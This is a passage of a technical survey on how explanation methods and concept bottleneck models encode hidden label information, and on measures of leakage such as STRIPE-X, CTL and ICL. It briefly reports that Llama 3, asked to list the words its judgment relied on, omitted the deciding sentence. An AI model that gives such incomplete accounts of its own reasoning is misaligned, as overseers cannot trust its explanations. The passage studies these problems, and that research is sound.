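### A definition of encoding

Researchers had so far recognised encoding mainly by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition. Let y be the label, v a set of positions in the input, and x_v the values at those positions. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly v, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with probability above zero,

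y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a

where a stands for the values shown. In other words, the fact that the selector picked these positions gives information about the label beyond what the values there give. In the toy example, learning that a review's fortieth word is a full stop leaves the odds of a good review at fifty-fifty. Learning that the selector picked that full stop makes a good review certain.

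The definition also covers a less obvious case, in which one input determines which of the others matters. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label copies a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and copies b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector that shows a when c is 1, and b when c is 0, conveys c without showing it, even though it always shows the coin that matters. Seeing a = 1 on its own implies only a 70% chance that the label is 1, but knowing that the selector chose to show a reveals that c is 1, which raises the chance to 90%.

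Puli and colleagues checked whether existing scores penalise this kind of encoding. They describe ROAR and FRESH as testing whether the unselected inputs still predict the label, and giving the best score if they don't. The encoding selector gets the best score because b and c are useless for predicting the label once a is removed. Yu's complement predictor relies on the same test, so it has the same weakness.

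EVAL-X does better because, when it scores explanations by the log-probability of the correct label, no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score. (Hsia and colleagues matched the model's accuracy, which is a looser standard.) But an encoding explanation can still outscore a non-encoding one that shows less useful inputs. This matters when designers limit highlight length, because the best possible explanation may exceed the limit.

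Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (average information that E_v gives about y, once x_v is known)

The penalty is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. An honest explanation can't score below −H(y), the score for guessing from the overall frequencies of the labels, so a large enough α pushes every encoding explanation below every honest one. For the three coins, with α at 20, the value the researchers used, the arithmetic gives these scores in nats, where closer to zero is better:

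| What the selector shows | Encodes? | Do the leftovers predict the label? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that counts, without c | yes | no | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | yes | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | yes | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| The coin that counts, and c | no | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |

In practice, researchers have to estimate the penalty with additional trained networks. A large α magnifies the errors in those estimates, but a small α still allows some encoding.

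STRIPE-X also exposed a weakness in REAL-X. In tests by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X always included the input that determined which other inputs mattered, while the jointly trained methods included it only 24% to 62% of the time. But Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one of four image patches in a task where a colour determined which animal picture counted. On every image, REAL-X left out the colour and encoded it in its choice of patch. Separate training does not prevent encoding when the highlight is too short to hold the evidence.

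Encoding also doesn't require a trained pair of networks. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had based its selection on. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. On more than 70% of the data, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69. No predictor was trained with Llama 3 to use its word choices, so this looks more like an incomplete explanation than a learned code, though the definition of encoding covers both.

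### Filling the gaps with random values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&amp;Seek*, traced one form of encoding to the zeros that many of these systems substitute for unpicked inputs. Suppose temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The selector can set the temperature to zero on warm days and show it on cold ones. The predictor then learns that zero means warm, and temperature appears unimportant on warm days. In tests with an even split of this kind, INVASE marked the deciding input as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the 50% that the theory allows.

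Their method replaces hidden values with random draws from the same feature's values elsewhere in the data, so that the predictor can't easily tell a hidden value from a real one. The median detection rate rose to 100%, matching REAL-X, even though the selector and predictor still trained jointly. Joint training therefore did little harm here once hidden values were hard to recognize.

The guarantee is exact only if the selector makes all-or-nothing picks and the random values fit the visible ones. Ellinson and colleagues drew each value independently, so a predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations. They found no sign of this, even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. But their experiments used numerical tables, digit images and gene data, and a random word in a sentence would probably be much easier to spot.

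The older design is still used for text. The rationale extractor in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) multiplies unselected words by zero and trains its two networks on a joint objective.

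## Concept bottleneck models: how concept scores come to carry extra information

Within a year of the publication of concept bottleneck models, researchers found that the concept scores carried extra information. These models should have less room to encode such information than models that highlight text, because the concept loss penalises scores that don't match the concept labels. Text highlights have no such labels, so training cannot penalise a selector for highlighting a comma to stand for "bad".

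### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary image network into a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding the concept losses. The constraint did little to reduce accuracy. On the bird photographs, the jointly trained network got about 97% of the attributes right and named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, 24.3% for sequential training and 24.0% for independent training. The second task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The root mean square error was 0.42 for joint and sequential training, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.44.

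The bottleneck also helped when the researchers pasted pictures of each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The joint network's error rate was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

The main attraction was that people could correct concept scores by hand, which researchers call intervention. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird network's reader uses log-odds, which are infinite for a certain answer, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for a "yes" and to the 5th for a "no".

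Intervention worked better for some networks than for others. Once all ten concepts were correct, independent training gave the lowest knee error, since its reader had learned from true values. When the researchers reduced λ for the joint knee network from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. They attributed this to scores that matched the true concepts less closely. Extra information hidden in the scores would have the same effect, because a correction overwrites that information.

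### More accurate than the concepts allow

If a network predicts the label better than the true concept values can, its concept scores must carry extra information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied this test to the knee X-rays. They trained networks with only one concept each and compared each with an oracle, a model that receives only the true value of that concept.

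| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single concept score predicted the arthritis grade almost as well as ten. The grade is itself one number, so the score may have come to represent the grade more closely, which would be a change in its meaning as much as a hidden code. The reported results include errors for the grade but not for the concept, so they can't distinguish a change in meaning from a hidden code.

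Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequentially trained networks were similar to the oracle and that only joint training encouraged the concept predictor to encode the label. Yet their sequential networks beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues investigated this further, using concepts that should have been useless.

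Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and knowing their true values would allow only 50% accuracy. They first trained a network to score the concepts, without using the odd-or-even labels. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from those scores, which reached 69% accuracy.

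The concept predictor was not trained to improve the label predictor's accuracy, but its scores still varied with how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5. The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Joint training adds an incentive to encode extra information in the concept scores. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the concepts gave the signs of only two. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, but otherwise the label depends on the missing third sign, so the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained networks with just two scores exceeded 90% at every λ tried up to 0.1. At a λ of 0.1, either score alone also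 predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a large λ, accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

### What rounding removes and what it leaves

Rounding concept scores can remove a leak completely. On toy data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports high accuracy with soft scores and near 50% with rounded ones.

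Rounding doesn't always work this well. It reduces each score to one bit, but a layer of 112 concepts still has 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. The concept loss controls most of those bits, because a wrong answer on a clear-cut concept raises the loss sharply. It has little control over scores near 0.50, which can flip with almost no change in the loss.

Even correct yes-or-no answers can carry a lot of information when combined. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of digit images with random planes and treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. They then used these concepts to predict whether the digit was odd or even.

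| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values (%) | Accuracy from soft scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

With 100 concepts, rounding the concept scores removed a third of the advantage over chance. The rest isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the true values of these concepts predict the label. But it means good predictions from hard concepts are not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

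In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried to make hard concepts competitive with soft ones. They train the label predictor only on true yes-or-no concept values, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in the concept scores. To classify a photograph, they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the concept predictor's probabilities and average the label predictor's predictions.

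Hard models usually lose accuracy, partly because separate scores cannot express correlations between concepts, such as matching wing and tail colors. An autoregressive concept predictor addresses this by predicting the concepts one at a time, using the photograph and its earlier predictions. Once it has sampled "black wings", it can make "black tail" almost certain. The table gives results on the bird photographs.

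| Model | All 112 concepts right at once (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The 0.1% overstates how badly the network predicted concepts, because a network that got each of the 112 concepts right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all of them right only about 3% of the time. Still, the network named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs while almost never getting all the concepts right. Correcting concepts made the soft joint networks worse and the hard ones better, which is stronger evidence of leakage. However, the hard models had a two-layer reader and the soft ones a linear reader, which may explain part of the difference. The autoregressive model took about five times as long to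 train.

There is a catch in the autoregressive model's 81.4%. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 answers. A network can therefore get all of them right by recognising the species and reproducing its list, and 81.4% is almost exactly the model's species accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that hard concepts can still identify the species under such labels. (CUB is the bird dataset.)

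Saralajew and colleagues went back to the original annotations, in which one crowd worker described each photograph. The majority-vote answers agree with these only about 82% of the time, and many of the disagreements occur because the part in question isn't visible. Classifiers given the workers' answers identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. But when the researchers trained a joint bottleneck on these annotations, a simple classifier could identify the species 57.2% of the time from its scores and 52.1% from the rounded scores. Rounding removed only about a quarter of the excess over 37.5%. Some of that excess may be legitimate, since a network can notice a feature that a hurried worker missed.

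### Wider units

Rounding makes each concept's channel narrower. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, made it wider, because they wanted accuracy even when the concept list was incomplete. Their writer produces two vectors for each concept, one for "true" and one for "false", together with a probability p that the concept is true. The reader receives a mixture:

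concept vector = p × "true" vector + (1 − p) × "false" vector

One of the bird experiments used 28 concepts with 16 numbers per vector. The layers that predict the label therefore receive 448 numbers, instead of the 28 that an ordinary bottleneck would pass on, although a person sees only the 28 probabilities.

The extra numbers let the writer hide information without increasing the concept loss, whereas a hidden bit in the black-wings example added 0.0023 nats. A linear formula, followed by a squashing function, turns the 32 numbers in a concept's two vectors into its probability. The writer can change those numbers in 31 independent directions without altering the probability, and the concept loss depends only on the probability.

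Intervention doesn't remove the extra information either. Setting p to 1 gives the reader the whole "true" vector, but the writer still computed that vector from the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their models could withstand a few wrong corrections, and suggested that the wrong vectors still carried useful information about the label. Photographs with similar "white wings" vectors also tended to show the same species.

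They saw this capacity as a strength. Accuracy rose by up to 45 percentage points on a synthetic task, and random corrections during training helped the models respond well to correct interventions. But the displayed probabilities no longer explain the whole prediction. In the 2026 audit, a concept embedding model trained on the per-photograph annotations identified species with 67.5% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 52.2% accuracy from the probabilities and 68.6% from the vectors.

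### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the design doesn't restrict each unit to information about its concept. The concept loss requires a unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

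Their remedy is an information bottleneck, a penalty on what a unit reveals about the input once the concept is known. Each unit z has a target that depends only on the true concept, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs the unit's value, and training adds a third term to the loss:

penalty = γ × ½ × (value before noise − target)², summed over the units

Two black-winged birds of different species now have the same target, so any difference between their scores adds to the loss. Because of the noise, a tiny difference conveys almost no information. The penalty, averaged over the data and before multiplying by γ, is at least as large as the extra information in the layer, measured in nats. That information can reduce the label loss by at most the same amount, so in principle, when γ is above 1, any such code adds more to the total loss than it removes,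 however faint it is.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much more the units revealed about those attributes than the true concepts did. The leakage figures below are percentages of the total uncertainty about the omitted attributes. In the robot-arm images, the network must name an object's shape, and the listed concepts barely help with that.

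| Model | Leakage, robot arm | Label accuracy, robot arm | Leakage, birds | Label accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| With penalty, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| With penalty, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

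On the robot-arm images, the penalty worked as intended, and accuracy fell to about what the concepts support. At low γ, enough hidden information remained for 92.7% accuracy, so the result depends heavily on γ. The autoregressive model's leakage figure is misleading because it describes the units before the program turns them into yes-or-no answers. The model's 24.2% accuracy suggests that little extra information reached the reader.

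The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. On the bird photographs, the differences in leakage are not much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, high γ reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. One likely reason is that the writer predicted only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly. When its prediction of a concept is uncertain, that prediction depends on the rest of the image and so carries information about it.

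The ordinary bottleneck also retained information about the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the label. Training neither rewarded nor penalized keeping this information, and even a low γ removed it.

Models with a low or medium γ also generally gained the most from interventions that corrected concepts, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, correcting many concepts could increase the error.

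### Wing colour read from the head

A concept score can match its annotations and still depend on the wrong part of the photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This also happened with independent training, where the concept predictor learns without feedback from the label predictor, so that feedback can't have caused it. But the evidence was a handful of pictures, and the researchers doubted that saliency methods were suitable for this test.

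Saralajew and colleagues used a more direct method. They built a network that computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could see which patch produced each score. With the majority-vote labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network mostly scored bodies, wings and tails from the head, the part that most easily distinguishes many species. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

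The concept labels themselves cause the scores to carry extra information here. If every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, recognising the species is a very effective way to lower the concept loss, even without any training signal from the classifier that reads the scores. Joint training raised the species accuracy recoverable from the patch network's scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

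This undermines intervention, and rounding the scores cannot fix it. A birdwatcher corrects the "wing colour" score after looking at the wing, but the part of the model that predicts the species has learned to treat that score as evidence about the bird's head. The audit also tested a concept embedding model by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

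### Random words as concepts

Many recent models avoid hand annotation. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model supplies their values by scoring how well each concept's text fits the image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that some of these designs barely depend on the concepts. When the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings of letters, these designs still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class task.

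If a matrix A turns image features into concept scores and a matrix B turns the scores into labels, the whole calculation is multiplication by a single matrix, BA. With enough concepts, B can undo A and recover an ordinary linear classifier, whose answers don't depend on what the concepts are named.

Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the writer, which prevents this cancellation. Replacing sensible concepts with random words then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. This is a real improvement, but accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The random-plane experiment had shown the same effect on a smaller scale, because a large set of arbitrary measurements can preserve much of an image.

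Tapli and colleagues also trained the reader to imitate an ordinary classifier with no bottleneck, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. This training rewards the reader for using any information in the scores that helps it match the other classifier, whether or not the concept names describe that information. They leave open whether the resulting models encode label information outside the stated concepts.

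## Detecting leakage in a concept layer, and whether it does harm

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether concept scores carry more information than their names suggest, though each misses some cases. They can check whether a network is more accurate than the true concepts allow, measure how much extra information the scores hold about the label, measure how much extra they hold about one another, or correct the scores and see what happens to the predicted label.

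The first is the test that Margeloiu and colleagues applied to knee X-rays. It can't detect leakage when the ceiling, the best accuracy the true concepts allow, is 100%, as it is for the bird photographs with all 112 majority-vote attributes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cut the list to 22 attributes, which lowered the ceiling to 83.6%.

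The accuracy ceiling also depends on the reader. In one toy task, the concepts fully determined the label, but not through a weighted sum, so a linear reader given the true concept values reached only 68.7% accuracy. A network with a more flexible reader could exceed that without any leakage, so the comparison is fair only between readers of the same kind.

### Measuring the extra information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose two bird species are equally common, and 75% of one species and 25% of the other have black wings. Someone who knows nothing about a bird can only give each species a 50% chance, with a loss of 0.693 nats. Someone who knows its true wing colour can be 75% confident of the species, which reduces the average loss to 0.562 nats. Wing colour therefore carries 0.131 nats of information about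 the species.

Suppose a network's yes-or-no answer for "black wings" matches the species 90% of the time. The remaining loss is 0.325 nats, so the answer carries 0.368 nats of information about the species, nearly three times as much as the true wing colour does. The network could still get the wing colour right for 85% of birds if its only errors were on birds whose wings are untypical of their species.

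Parisini and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for concept-task leakage:

CTL = (I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)) / H(label)

H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before the concept is known, here 0.693 nats. CTL counts negative values as zero and averages over the concepts. In this example it is (0.368 − 0.131) / 0.693, or 0.34. In the earlier example of backlit wings, CTL would be 1, the maximum, because the true colour carried no information about the species and the scores 0.92 and 0.88 identified the species.

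Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. ICL is above zero if a network's wing and tail scores predict each other better than real wings and tails do. Before the comparison, each mutual information is divided by the square root of the product of the two concepts' uncertainties.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different quantity, I(label; predicted concepts | true concepts), which is the information the predicted concepts add about the label once the true concepts are known. In the wing example it is 0.254 nats, slightly more than the 0.237 that subtraction gives, because subtraction lets information the network has lost about the wings cancel some of the leaked information.

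The difference can be much larger with several concepts. Suppose two scores each look like a coin flip, but they agree for one species and disagree for the other. Neither score alone helps predict the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero. Makonnen's measure uses all the scores together and would detect the code.

### How well the measures work

Two of Parisini's networks show why accuracy alone is not enough to detect leakage. Both got essentially every concept and label right on simple 3D shapes, and they differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. Setting every concept to its true value made no difference to the network with λ = 0.1, but it cut the label accuracy of the network with λ = 0.01 by about 67 percentage points, even though that network's yes-or-no concept predictions were already correct. CTL and ICL both clearly distinguished the two networks.

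Across eight datasets, the researchers compared the scores with an intervention gap, which is the accuracy of a reader trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the network's own reader when someone corrects every concept. The correlation with this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

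These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers varied λ by a factor of up to 10,000, and a low λ both increases leakage and worsens the response to corrections. Anything that tracked λ would therefore correlate with the gap. Better evidence is that CTL and ICL stayed near zero for networks that pass only yes-or-no answers to a separately trained reader, while the older score did not. Leakage was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts the task needed.

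Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on synthetic data, where they controlled the leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, and others affected only the predicted concepts and the label. They trained one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. They estimated leakage as the difference between the two classifiers' average losses.

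The estimate fell as leakage fell in nearly every setting, but its quality depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, worked best. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative estimates, even though the true amount of information cannot be negative. Their estimates also barely responded to changes in leakage when data were scarce or noisy. A low estimate can therefore mean that the second classifier failed to find the leak. The experiment showed that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that it gives the right number of nats.

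Leakage is harder still to measure in concept embeddings, which use a vector for each concept. Estimates of mutual information are biased in ways that depend on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the figure for a yes-or-no concept from the figure for a 16-number vector, and compared vectors only with other vectors. As they increased λ and the rate of random corrections during training, leakage in the displayed probabilities fell, but the vectors came to hold more information about other concepts. Someone who measured only the probabilities would miss this increase and conclude that leakage was going away.

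Correcting the concepts isn't a reliable test for leakage in these models either, because they can respond well to corrections even when leakage is severe. A correction makes the reader use the vector for the right answer, and training with corrections can teach the writer to put more information about the label in that vector than in the one for the wrong answer. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird photographs and one toy dataset, but not on three others.

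### A clean score and a complete bypass

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which they know the rule behind every label. Each picture shows a cartoon robot, and a network must decide whether it is a "Glorp" or a "Drent" from parts like the head, mouth and feet. To imitate an incomplete concept list, the researchers replaced the concept of pointy feet with the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures. The test pictures include four more shapes, so for 40% of the test robots, every foot concept on the list is false and the list can't convey whether the feet are pointy.

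The researchers trained four kinds of model on this list. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a spread of possible vectors, and the energy-based model learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. The leakage scores below come from one training run per model, and the accuracies come from ten. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers supplied the true concepts for every robot whose label seemed likely to change. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

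| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before corrections (%) | Accuracy after corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the robot's label directly from the image without using its concept predictions. The leakage scores examine only the concept predictions, so they can't detect this complete bypass. The concepts affected the label only through the image encoding that both predictions shared, and they reduced accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points when the researchers removed the concept terms from the training loss.

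Another of their tests does depend on what the reader uses. They "corrected" each model with its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no, so none of its answers changed. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something besides those answers. On the robots they intervened on, accuracy fell by 18.0 points for concept embeddings, 17.7 for the probabilistic model and 6.0 for the energy-based model. It didn't fall for the plain model. Its scores did contain extra information, as its CTL of 0.0523 indicates, but its reader apparently didn't use it.

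This test also helps explain why true corrections can hurt. In another experiment, a bottleneck model learned from concept labels supplied by a vision-language model. Replacing its concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points on the affected robots, and replacing them with its own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3. Most of the loss therefore came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were.

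The accuracy of a similar model trained on 25 bird species fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers supplied the true value of every concept, while that of a model trained on human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird result comes from a single run without the rounded-answer control. Part of the fall may be because the automatic concept scores never matched the human annotations.

### Can leakage be harmless?

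Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, a rating of how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the network encodes signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor can't check an important reason for the recommendation. Correcting the grade could also change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade. They advise first testing how well the true concepts predict the label. If no model can predict the label well from those concepts and nobody can annotate more, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

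Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same problem and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because real concept lists are usually incomplete, he thinks that banning leakage would make these models too inaccurate to be useful, and that designers should control it instead. He calls leakage benign when the concept layer can be divided into a part that corrections change and a residual R that they leave alone, and two conditions hold:

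- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the information about the label Y that the input X adds to the true concepts C.
- **Localisation:** whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage this, he adds the label loss that the model would have if someone corrected every concept. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss maximises sufficiency, but he has no equivalent proof for localisation. He hypothesises that gradient descent favours simple solutions, and that using a concept where corrections already put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

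His main test used the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict model, with independently trained writer and reader, named the species correctly in 47.61% of photographs. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside the concept scores, trained with the new loss, reached 73.31%. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the strict model's, with an AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%, and correcting them made it more accurate. Some leaky models trained without the new loss hardly benefited from corrections.

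He also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of the five with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the strict one. This is good evidence that the new loss makes the reader give the concepts large weights. But the comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of 500 smaller weights, which could be large. On at least 25.7% of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the strict model was wrong, and the 22 concepts probably can't explain most of those answers.

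Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without offering a testable definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) had offered one. It defines a model as interpretable to a person if that person reaches the same results by reasoning from the same inputs in human terms. Someone who saw only the 22 concept scores would often reach different results from the leaky model. However, the definition allows for degrees of interpretability, which fits Espinosa Zarlenga's reply that a partial explanation is still useful.

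He also argues that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list either. This is less convincing. Although the list can't explain why the bird belongs to its species, it does explain why the strict model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong, and a person checking the model needs that explanation.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), who include Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors, take the argument about corrections further. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the average loss by an arbitrarily large amount, even in a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit, so it shows that serious harm is possible, not that it is common.

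Suppose, for example, that the writer scores brown wings as black in dark photographs, and an extra unit indicates that the photograph is dark. The reader learns to reverse the wing score whenever that unit is on. If a birdwatcher corrects the score to brown, the reader still reverses it and treats the wings as black.

People will rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also examined what happens when only some have been corrected. They drew 80 lists of 50 concepts for the bird photographs, trained models with a side channel on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average label loss by 0.0019, whereas without it the same corrections had increased the label loss by 0.0198. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss was at some point higher than before any correction. The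 largest such increase averaged 0.0054, nearly three times the final reduction.

They then added a penalty for any increase in label loss when one more concept is corrected during training. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the largest increase in label loss fell to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, although concept predictions were slightly worse than in models trained without either loss. An order counts as harmful even if the increase is tiny, so 51.4% overstates the remaining practical problem.

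Some of this harm may come from partial corrections rather than leakage. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept but not a related one can give the predictor a combination of concept values that never appeared in training, even when the concept list is complete. Parisini and colleagues treated a poor response to corrections as certain evidence of leakage. That claim now looks too strong when only some concepts are corrected.

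Leaked information can also be useless on unfamiliar inputs. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the concept embeddings of robots with new foot shapes, and it could tell pointy from flat feet almost perfectly. A classifier trained on the familiar shapes scored between 30% and 90% on the new ones, depending on the training run. The embeddings contained the missing concept, but in a form that the part of the model that reads them could barely use, because it had also learned only from familiar feet.

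## Side channels and skip connections that bypass a concept layer

The energy-based robot classifier showed almost no leakage because it identified the robot without using its concept predictions. That bypass came from an unusual design, but most modern networks contain similar paths by default, and builders of concept models often add one deliberately.

### The shared vector in a transformer

In a plain stack of layers, each layer receives only what the layer below it produces. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the result:

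output = h + f(h)

Here h is the vector (list of numbers) that enters the layer, and f(h) is what the layer computes from it. Engineers use skip connections because they make deep networks much easier to train. If a layer has nothing useful to add, it can output zeros and h passes through unchanged.

Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, use skip connections throughout. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own vector, and every layer adds to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A later layer can use anything an earlier layer added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it out.

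If a designer inserts a layer of named concepts halfway up a transformer in the same way as any other layer, a skip connection adds the layer's input, h, to its output. The next layer still receives everything in h, so training could shrink the concepts' contribution to nearly nothing without losing accuracy. The concept layer is a bottleneck only if its output replaces h. This has to happen for every token, because attention, which moves information between tokens, could otherwise copy the missing information from a token whose h was not replaced.

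Skip connections that stay entirely before or entirely after the concept layer do no harm, since only a path that spans the layer can bypass it. The simplest place to cut every such path is at the end of a language model, just before the matrix that scores each possible word, because that matrix receives only one vector per token.

### Why designers add a second path

A strict bottleneck can lose a lot of accuracy if its concept list is incomplete, as Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues found in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) using small pictures of clothing. One of their eight concepts, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts alike. A linear classifier given the true concepts classified 60.0% of the items correctly, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network.

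A side channel supplies what the concepts miss. Designers have built it in several ways:

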